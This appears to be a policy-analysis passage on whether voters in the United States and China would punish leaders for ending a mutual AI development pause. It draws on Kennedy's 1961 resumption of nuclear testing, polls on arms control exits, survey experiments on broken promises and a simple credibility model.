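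By mid-1961 some American officials suspected that the Soviets were secretly testing nuclear weapons underground. A panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that secret tests were possible but found no evidence of any. The Joint Chiefs of Staff scorned its report, but Kennedy did not resume American tests. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would start testing again, blaming the international situation and French tests. It set off about 50 explosions that autumn.

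Kennedy called the Soviet decision "atomic blackmail", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy May Raise Test Issue At U.N*. In early September he ordered underground tests, saying the country had "no other choice". His offer to ban all tests that produced fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions above ground, stayed open until 9 September, but Moscow did not accept it. The first American underground test took place on 15 September, and tests in the atmosphere began in April 1962.

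Kennedy did not strictly break a promise, because the formal American commitment had expired and any remaining commitment depended on Soviet restraint. The case is therefore weak evidence about the inconsistency penalty, but better evidence about the policy effect of a restart after a rival's undeniable breach.

### What Americans thought of restarting the tests

*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) has the fullest record of public opinion. It compares 42 national and 18 state polls on testing, though it gives some results only as ranges. Louis Harris, a pollster who had worked on Kennedy's 1960 campaign, asked Americans to look back on the decision and reported the results in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963).

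| Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1960, Minnesota | Restarting tests that year | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
| January–July 1961, three polls | Restarting, since talks had produced no treaty | 50–69% in favour |
| September 1961, Minnesota | The American restart after the Soviet one | 89% approved |
| November 1961, national | Testing in the atmosphere | More opposed than in favour |
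| January 1962, national | Testing in the atmosphere | More in favour than opposed, but under 50% |
| March 1962, national | Testing in the atmosphere | 60–69% in favour |
| July 1963, national | Kennedy's 1961 decision | 82% approved, 10% opposed |

Most Americans already wanted to resume nuclear testing before the Soviet Union resumed its own. Support may have grown less since 1960 than it appears, because the 1961 questions reminded people that years of talks had failed and the 1960 question did not. Even so, Kennedy could probably have resumed testing in July with majority support, without a Soviet breach to justify it. He waited, which suggests that he saw too little gain in testing or feared the arms race that might follow. Public support makes a restart politically safe, but a president may still decide against it.

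Graham thinks the political risk lay in continuing the nuclear test moratorium rather than ending it, because Eisenhower and Kennedy were defying majority opinion and giving their opponents an opening. His view fits 1961 better than 1960, when half of Minnesotans thought restarting tests was a poor idea.

An earlier poll shows why the Soviet breach had such a large effect. In March 1955 the National Opinion Research Center asked whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests, and 80% wanted to continue. It then asked those people about an agreement under which every country, including Russia, would stop. Graham combines the answers:

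- 15% wanted the United States to stop in any case.
- 50% wanted to continue, but thought a joint agreement to stop was a good idea.
- 27% wanted to continue and opposed an agreement.
- 8% had no opinion.

In a 1955 poll, about 65% supported a joint halt, but only 15% would have kept to it alone. After the joint halt collapsed in 1961, 89% of Minnesotans approved of the American restart, so at most 11% objected. The 1955 poll would have predicted this reaction quite well.

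Gallup found the same pattern later in the decade. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* reports that in April 1957, 64% thought the United States should stop testing if all other nations did. A year later, Gallup asked about stopping without mentioning other countries, and 28% were in favour and 60% against. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, a poll showing two-thirds support for a pause is very little evidence of how many people would still support it after China left.

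The reasons people gave Harris were mostly about the rivalry with Russia. Staying ahead was the main reason for 45% of the public, and 13% said there had been no other choice. Only 5% said that the tests stood up to Russia, so few people consciously approved because the decision looked tough. People may still have thought better of Kennedy for looking tough, as Friedman's work on hawkish positions would suggest. Of those who objected, 4% of the public mentioned health and 3% said that two wrongs don't make a right. Harris listed nobody who objected that Kennedy had gone back on his word. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the article, so the president's party evidently saw no need to hide the decision.

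### Underground tests and tests in the atmosphere

Americans reacted differently to the two steps of the restart. They approved almost unanimously of underground tests, which released little or no fallout. Atmospheric tests would have put more fallout into the air they breathed. In November 1961, just after the Soviet explosions ended, Gallup found that more people opposed such tests than supported them.

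In a state poll that month, 55% of Iowans wanted to test in the atmosphere and 32% did not. Fear of fallout was the most common reason for objecting, given by 36% of opponents. The September question also asked about something the president had already done, which tends to attract support, while the November one asked about a proposal. But wording alone can't easily explain the gap between 89% and less than half. Many people who accepted a restart in principle seem to have objected to a form of it that could hurt them.

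This part of the story most closely resembles AI, because the danger came from the country's own programme as well as its rival's. It fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban, and a ban to no rules. A president who restarted AI development under strict safety rules would be in roughly Kennedy's position that September, while one who restarted it without them would be closer to his position in November.

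The resistance did not last. By January more people favoured atmospheric tests than opposed them, and by March at least 60% were in favour. That month Kennedy argued on television that the Soviet tests threatened American nuclear superiority. He promised to keep fallout low and offered to call off the tests if Moscow signed a treaty first. Time's *The Atom* reported that he had neutralised the opposition at home, "such as it was". The speech can't have caused all of the change, since opinion had begun to shift before it. Time also reported that in November he had rejected a plan to explode a few weapons only as a reprisal.

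His delay probably helped abroad as well. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, written by a State Department official two days after the atmospheric tests began, reported that reactions in India and other non-aligned countries were milder than expected. Battle thought this was partly because Moscow had broken the moratorium first and partly because the United States had clearly been reluctant to test.

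### Kennedy's approval and the 1962 elections

Polls did not detect any harm to Kennedy's popularity from the underground tests. Time's *High Wire Act* gives his Gallup approval as 71% in July 1961 and 79% the following March. The Berlin crisis, in which East Germany built its wall in August, probably contributed more to the rise than the tests did. By the summer of 1962 his approval was back to 69%, which Time blamed on his fight with the steel companies and a fall in the stock market. The atmospheric tests began in the same few weeks, so they may also have lowered his approval, although most people had told Gallup in March that they wanted them.

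Another reason the November 1962 midterm elections are a poor test is that the Cuban missile crisis broke out two weeks before the vote. Kennedy's approval rose from 61% in late October to 74% in November, according to Gallup. Time's *Polls* reported that 56% of likely voters backed Democratic candidates for the House shortly before the election, almost the same as the 56.5% of the vote the party won in its 1958 landslide. Democrats kept both chambers, and any votes they may have lost because of the restart were too few to detect.

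Few voters may have been thinking about nuclear tests. When Gallup asked people in 1959 to name the country's most important problem, between 1% and 3% mentioned nuclear testing. In December 1961, three months after the restart, 3% of Minnesotans named bomb tests as the problem Congress should deal with first. The share who approved of the restart was about 30 times as large. Kennedy's case therefore supports two of the three views. Voters accepted a restart blamed on a rival, and hardly any seem to have cared enough to vote on it.

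### When the rival's guilt was in dispute

In Kennedy's case, the Soviet Union had announced its own breach. The United States has since left, or threatened to leave, several nuclear commitments when the other side denied wrongdoing or had clearly done nothing wrong, each time under Donald Trump.

| Commitment | Who had made it | The other side's conduct | Next national election |
|---|---|---|---|
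| Iran nuclear deal, left in May 2018 | Barack Obama | International inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits | November 2018: Republicans lost the House |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, left in August 2019 | Ronald Reagan | The United States and NATO accused Russia of deploying a banned missile; Russia denied it | November 2020: Trump lost |
| Halt to nuclear test explosions, questioned in October 2025 | Congress and George H. W. Bush, in 1992 | No known Russian or Chinese nuclear explosion since 1996 | November 2026: Republicans lost both chambers |
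| New START limits on long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 | Obama, extended by Joe Biden | Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 | November 2026: Republicans lost both chambers |

The losses in the last column can't show whether any of the four decisions to abandon arms control changed a vote. The president's party usually loses House seats at midterm elections, and the pandemic dominated the 2020 election.

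The second column matters more for a pause. Trump had made none of these commitments. He had campaigned against the Iran deal in 2016, so he kept a promise to his voters by leaving it, and the inconsistency penalty could hardly apply to him. His reasons also went beyond whether Iran was complying. He said the deal was too weak and too short, and cited documents that Israel had captured as proof that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. An American pause on AI might end the same way, if voters elected someone who had opposed it from the start. Beijing would therefore have to consider how long the leader who made the pledge was likely to stay in office.

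The INF Treaty is a closer match for an accusation the public cannot check. The Obama administration had already accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and the NATO allies endorsed the charge in December 2018, before the United States formally withdrew. Trump therefore had an accusation from the other party's administration and support from foreign governments that had seen evidence. The president in the AI example might lack both. The treaty also left China free to build the missiles it banned, which Trump complained about. A two-country pause on AI would have the same weakness if a third country began to catch up.

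In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries because of their testing programmes. His energy secretary said within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. A president who ordered a real explosion would be going against long-standing public support for a mutual ban. In 1988, 85% of Americans approved of negotiating with the Soviets to end both countries' tests, and in 1994, 80% wanted the president to push for a test ban. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which was campaigning for a ban, collected these figures, but independent polling firms did the surveys. Both figures are decades old, and neither question mentioned a rival that was already testing. Most Americans also favoured a joint ban in the 1950s, but still backed Kennedy when he resumed testing.

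### A limit that ran out

A commitment can end without anyone breaking it, as New START did when it reached its fixed end date in February 2026. Its expiry left the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in about 50 years. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports a YouGov poll in which 91% of Americans, including 89% of Trump voters, supported a cap on both arsenals. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, paid for the poll jointly with ReThink Media and was running an advertising campaign for new limits. Its interest might account for some of the 91%, but not for a majority that large.

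NTI also says that few Americans knew the treaty was expiring. Almost everyone supported the policy, but its end attracted little notice. Few likely voters in Puck's July poll named even national security as a top issue, so the lapsed treaty is unlikely to have decided many votes in the midterm elections nine months after it expired.

Finke's grading of conditions suggests that a fixed end date would make an AI pause easy to verify, but it would also give a president the least noticeable way to end the pause. The president could let it expire without accusing China or announcing a reversal, and voters would have no broken promise to react to. They might still notice the end of a pause more than they noticed the end of New START, because laboratories would soon start training new models, whereas neither the United States nor Russia had to build new warheads when the treaty lapsed.

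### Broken campaign promises

Kennedy's case leaves open how much a plainly broken promise hurts a politician, but an experiment outside security policy helps answer that. Researchers ran it through YouGov in the summer of 2024 with 4,277 American adults. Respondents read about Gary Clark, a fictional state legislator from their own party, who had made a statement about tax breaks for large companies. The statement was either a clear promise that matched what they wanted or a vague comment about growth and jobs. Clark then voted either with or against their wishes, and they rated him from 0 to 10.

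| What Clark had said | How he voted | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clear promise | As respondents wished | 6.75 |
| Vague statement | Against their wishes | 4.89 |
| Clear promise | Against their wishes | 4.36 |
| Vague statement | Against their wishes, after an economic shock | 5.31 |
| Clear promise | Against their wishes, after an economic shock | 4.81 |

Breaking the clear promise lowered Clark's rating by 2.39 points. Most of that drop came from the vote itself, because the same vote lowered his rating by 1.86 points when he had made only a vague statement. The broken promise accounts for the other 0.53 points, or just over a fifth of the total. Its true share could be larger, because some people who read the vague statement probably took it as a promise to do what they wanted, and so were also punishing a broken promise.

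The economic shock gave Clark an excuse for his vote. Respondents who opposed tax breaks, for example, were told that companies had begun moving to countries that offered them. The shock raised ratings by about 0.4 points both for the Clark who broke his promise and for the Clark who had been vague. The gap between them stayed at about half a point, so the shock made respondents more willing to accept the vote but not to overlook the broken promise.

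The YouGov results are a reason not to assume that a good excuse removes the inconsistency penalty. They make it more plausible that the new information in Levy and colleagues' war experiment made people like the policy better without excusing the broken promise. If so, a president who blames China gains mainly by making voters want the restart, and still loses some support for breaking the promise. But the companies in the tax story had not broken an agreement with Clark. A partner's cheating gives voters a reason to think the promise no longer holds, which an economic shock does not.

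Vagueness also protected Clark's reputation. On a scale for keeping promises, respondents rated him 5.03 after the vague statement and 3.98 after the clear one, although his vote was the same. People who liked his vote did not rate him lower for having been vague. A president who wants room to restart AI development therefore has good reason to promise a pause in general terms, and a rival has good reason to give such a promise little weight.

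In the experiment, breaking the promise always meant doing something the respondent opposed, so the results cannot show how people react when a politician breaks a promise in order to do what they want. A president who restarted AI development with public support would be in that position.

### Missed climate targets

Like an AI pause, a climate target is a promise of restraint made to other countries, with a number that outsiders can check. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) studied whether American voters punish politicians who neglect such targets under the Paris Agreement, which has no formal penalties.

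In one of three survey experiments, people chose between invented candidates who differed in background and in their positions on several issues. A candidate's position on the American climate commitment was among the strongest influences on their choice, in both general elections and Democratic primaries. Earlier research had found that environmental positions had little effect on votes, so this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

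Another experiment varied whether the president's policies would meet the American target and whether similar countries were on course to meet theirs. Respondents disapproved of missing the target, and disapproved more strongly when the other countries were on course. They also thought a failure would hurt America's international reputation. Republicans, Democrats and independents all reacted this way. But when Republicans had other policies to consider, their disapproval did not affect which candidate they chose. A Republican voter could similarly dislike the end of an AI pause and still vote for the president who ended it.

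The last experiment was meant to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the policy. Everyone read about a president with generally pro-climate policies, and some also read that these would probably help the country meet its target. Those who did approved of the president more. Casler and colleagues conclude that people care about the commitment itself, beyond liking green policy in general. The separation is imperfect because a policy likely to help meet a target also sounds more effective than one described only as pro-climate.

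They argue that targets work by giving voters a simple test of whether a country is on course. In about 95,000 American television news segments from 2009 to 2020, mentions of the Paris Agreement were associated with more of this pass-or-fail language. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could give voters a similar test, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly.

The effect of leaving a real agreement is less certain. Casler and colleagues expect voters to hold leaders to inherited pledges as well as their own. They cite a 2017 survey, taken after Trump announced that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, in which 55% of Americans thought the decision had hurt their country's leadership in the world. But Trump had campaigned on leaving, and many of the people who objected had presumably never supported him.

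### A danger abroad and a danger at home

Leaders usually choose when to leave an agreement, and they tend to leave when they expect little punishment, so the American exits under Trump probably understate what a less protected president would suffer. This is less of a problem with Kennedy's case, because Moscow determined the timing, but it is only one case, and his rival had openly broken the pledge. No example involves a president who personally made a pause pledge, broke it while the other side complied, and then faced the voters.

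The public may also see AI development differently from nuclear testing. Americans had feared Soviet bombs for a decade, and they saw their own tests as protection. In the polls Graham collected, support for continued testing averaged 60% from 1946 to 1963. In 1957, 60% also believed that tests were necessary for developing peaceful nuclear power. Fallout worried people less than the protests of the time suggest, and in November 1961, 61% did not think there was enough of it in the air to be dangerous. Kennedy returned to a policy that most people had supported before the moratorium, while a president who restarted AI development might be returning to a pace that most Americans had already thought too fast.

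## Whether publics in China and elsewhere would react differently

A joint pause would also depend on China's leaders keeping their promise, but almost all the evidence so far concerns American voters. Chinese citizens cannot vote a national leader out of office for restarting AI training. Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian governments. If he is right, an American pledge would reassure Beijing more than a Chinese pledge would reassure Washington.

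### Audience costs without elections

The political scientist Jessica Weeks disputed this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that an autocratic leader can face audience costs when groups at home can punish the leader, those groups dislike backing down, and foreign governments can see all this. She had mostly elites in mind, who must act together because an official who moves against the leader alone is easy to remove. In data on military disputes, threatened countries were about as likely to respond with military action to single-party states as to democracies. Weeks inferred that they found both kinds of threat similarly believable. The exceptions included personalist regimes, in which the leader can stop elites from organising.

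China is a single-party state, but it may not meet all three conditions. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) cites a 1993 estimate that fewer than 500 people choose the country's leaders, mainly members of the party's Central Committee, retired revolutionaries and generals. Xi Jinping has since abolished the limit on presidential terms and taken a third term as party leader, so these people probably have less power over him than they had over his predecessors. Any who objected to an AI restart would do so in private, so Washington might never hear of their objections and would then not be reassured by them.

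Street protest is easier to see. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that anti-foreign protests are risky for the government to allow and damaging to suppress. When Beijing allows one, other governments can infer that it would find it hard to make a concession. This helps a government that wants to look tough, but a pause pledge is a promise of restraint. Nationalist crowds would be unlikely to object if China raced to catch up with the United States. Their protests could make a Chinese threat to restart more believable, but not a promise to hold back. Protests would support that promise only if people opposed the restart itself, and the government would have little reason to let them protest against it.

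The government can also influence what people know. A laboratory could restart in secret, or state media could report the restart as a response to American cheating. But research that Li and Chen cite found that censors tolerated even explicit attacks on leaders and deleted posts that might lead to street protests.

Public anger therefore reaches the leadership. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, 2024) reports that many Chinese people were angry that their army had not done more when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite Beijing's warnings. Xi still began his third term as party leader two months later. The army held large exercises around Taiwan after the visit, which may have calmed some critics, so the case doesn't show that a Chinese leader can safely ignore them.

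### Broken commitments in Chinese surveys

In 2014 Li and Chen gave 3,261 Chinese adults a version of Tomz's invasion story in which China, not the United States, had to decide whether to intervene. The table shows how much higher disapproval was when the government escalated and then backed out than when it stayed out from the start. The American figures are from Tomz's original experiment.

| What the government did before backing out | China | United States |
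|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 points | 16 points |
| Made a show of force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without losing troops | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and lost troops | 13 points | 32 points |

Respondents in the two countries penalized their governments by similar amounts for backing down from a spoken threat. But the American penalty doubled as the president went further before backing down, while the Chinese penalty did not grow steadily. Li and Chen suspect that Chinese respondents gave their government credit for using its military, which offset some of the blame. In China, most of the extra disapproval after a spoken threat came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, and the fall in approval was too small to be statistically significant. In the United States, approval fell by 12 points.

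Li and Chen worried that a story about China driving out an invader would seem odd in a country that officially opposes intervention, so in May 2015 they asked another 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when China promised troops and then sent none or withdrew them midway than when it never offered any. The mission failed in every version, so the gap can't be due to the outcome.

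This case resembles an AI pause more than a military threat does, because the government was letting down its partners in a joint effort. Of the 256 critics who gave a usable reason, 158 mentioned damage to China's international reputation and credibility. In a separate question to all respondents, 78% said countries must honour their commitments, and 17% said it depended on the situation. One of the 17% wanted China to break its promises to countries that broke theirs, and a leader blaming Washington would make the same argument.

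All of these people were judging a government that had promised to act and then did not. Restarting AI development would be "backing in", or acting after promising not to. *Type II Audience Costs* (Quek 2017) divides the resulting loss of support into two parts. The leader loses support for being inconsistent and also loses the "nonbelligerence dividend", the support that comes from peaceful conduct. A Chinese leader would have an equivalent dividend to lose only if the public had liked the pause.

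Li and Chen also compared party members with other people, which bears on Weeks's argument because members are closer to the elites who could remove a leader. Backing out raised disapproval by 6.3 points among members and by 11 points among everyone else. With samples of that size, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in three, but the result still gives no evidence that members judge a leader more harshly for backing out than other people do.

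Disapproval matters only if people act on it. When asked what they would do if they were unhappy with a foreign policy, 40% of respondents said they would do nothing, 17% would complain on social media, 11% would complain to the government and 2% would protest. Among those who had just disapproved of the peacekeeping decision, 4% said they would protest. Li and Chen argue that even online complaints worry a government that fears unrest, and that a leader overthrown by protesters loses more than one voted out of office. That may be so, but an overthrow is also much less likely than an election defeat.

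### A Chinese leader who blames Washington

Other experiments suggest that a Chinese leader would find it easier to defend a restart than a pause that the Americans seemed to be breaking. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out. Approval also rose when the government said that restraint now would bring success later, or recalled how foreign powers had wronged China.

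A leader who wanted to keep the pause could therefore denounce Washington in general terms and tell people that patience would leave China stronger. One who wanted to end it could present American cheating as the latest in a long history of injustices. An explicit warning, such as "if America trains one more model, so will we", would be riskier, because the leader would then lose support by not restarting. However, the experiments concerned territory, and people may feel less strongly about computing power.

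Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked people in 2015 about a crisis with Japan in which China's leader made concessions. Four ways of conceding won more approval than conceding without explanation:

- turning to economic sanctions instead of force
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation
- pointing to what a conflict would cost China's development
- accepting mediation by the United Nations

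The exception was backing down after American military threats, which lowered approval below the level for a plain concession, especially among nationalists and hawks. If an American president used military threats to hold China to a pause, complying could become politically harder for China's leader. International inspectors would probably be easier to accept, and a pause that China's leader could describe as protecting the economy might be too.

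The appeal to peace could draw on existing opinion in China. In a survey of 1,485 people that Quek described in Good Authority's *Nationalism in China is running high*, 70% thought avoiding war should be the most important principle of Chinese foreign policy. But people who hold that view might still accept an AI restart, since it is not a war and a leader could call it defensive.

The Chinese public is also wary of Washington. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults conducted from late October 2025 to 1 January 2026. In it, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's security, and 62% wanted their government to retaliate in a trade war even if this hurt China's own economy. Asked how China should respond to continued American limits on chip exports, 40% chose restricting exports of rare earths, metals that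 electronics makers need, 35% chose investing more in Chinese chips, 21% chose getting round the limits through other countries, and only 4% chose negotiating. The questions were about trade and technology, not slowing AI, so the answers are better evidence of how people would react to an accusation against Washington than of whether they would want a pause. They fit what Steinberg and Tan found during the trade war.

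In experiments in Japan about its dispute with China, *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (2024) found that excuses that protected a leader at home generally did little for the leader's reputation in the other country. A Chinese leader could likewise convince most citizens that Washington had cheated without convincing Americans.

### How far to trust the answers

Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, describes two problems with surveys in China. First, some people hide their views. In one study, about 95% of respondents supported Xi when asked directly, but only 65–70% did in a list experiment, which asks people how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Second, online panels contain too many young, urban and educated people, along with some bots and respondents who rush through for the money.

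Self-censorship distorts experiments less than ordinary polls because it affects every experimental group, but it can still shrink the measured differences between groups. If a quarter of the people who disapprove hide it, which is close to one estimate that Truex cites, the surveys would record only three-quarters of any rise in disapproval. The 12-point rise that Li and Chen found for an empty threat would then really be 16 points, the same as the American figure. The two publics may therefore differ less than the table suggests, at least over spoken threats.

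Some answers could be biased in the other direction. Truex quotes a warning that Chinese respondents may treat a survey like an exam and look for the correct answer, and "Countries must honour their commitments" sounds like a correct answer. But about 41% of the people in Li and Chen's 2014 surveys criticised the government's handling of the hypothetical invasion, though people might be more careful about criticising a real decision by Xi. The surveys are also more than a decade old, and research in China has become harder since.

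### Hawks and military AI in nine countries

Chinese and American hawks could both welcome a restart, each blaming the other country. The best comparison is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

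Among otherwise similar people, each extra point on a seven-point scale of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more support for military AI, also on a seven-point scale. The link was fairly even across the countries, including China and the United States. Average support was higher in China and Taiwan than elsewhere, and people there distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. How useful people think AI is in general had the strongest link to their support, and it predicts their view of military AI much better than whether they are Chinese.

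Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some people may think their country must have a dangerous technology if rivals are developing it. If so, fear of AI would not always lead people to want restraint, in China or anywhere else. The survey can't confirm this explanation because it measured everything at one time, and people may simply have rated AI as both very promising and very risky.

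In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Trust in China made no clear difference to that support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. This is weak evidence against the idea that distrust of Beijing is enough to make people want more AI, since the survey covered weapons and intelligence, not ending a pause.

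How hawkish the Chinese public appears depends on the survey question. Weiss found in five other Chinese surveys that attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and more so among internet users and elites. The government is most likely to notice the views of these groups, so the opinion that reaches Xi may favour a restart more than national opinion does.

### When only one public punishes a restart

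Suppose that American voters would punish a president for ending the pause and the Chinese public would not punish Xi. Beijing could then put the chance of an American restart at 10%, while Washington put the chance of a Chinese one at 40%. As in the earlier example, let each side gain 1 from a pause that both keep and lose 4 if it holds back while the other restarts. The average results of holding back are

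China: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5

United States: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0

The American promise is more credible, so China would want the pause. The United States would do better to stay out, because its voters' willingness to enforce the pledge reassures Beijing but does not reduce the risk from China.

A president who made the pledge anyway would take a political risk that Xi would not. If China restarted in secret, the president could keep the pause and let the United States fall behind, or restart and risk punishment from voters who had seen no proof that China cheated. Xi would face no such penalty, so he could restart as soon as the gain seemed worth it.

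Even if both leaders stood to lose the same amount, Beijing could judge the American president's political risk more easily than Washington could judge the Chinese leader's. Beijing can read American polls and watch the opposition attack the president, whereas Washington has to guess what senior Communist Party officials think. Public anger in China is nearly as hard to interpret. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that outsiders can take state-led outrage as a sign of serious intent or as a bluff.

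China could make up for this by offering reassurance that doesn't depend on its public, such as letting inspectors monitor its largest data centres. The United States would gain from holding back only if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese restart below the one-in-five threshold from the earlier example.
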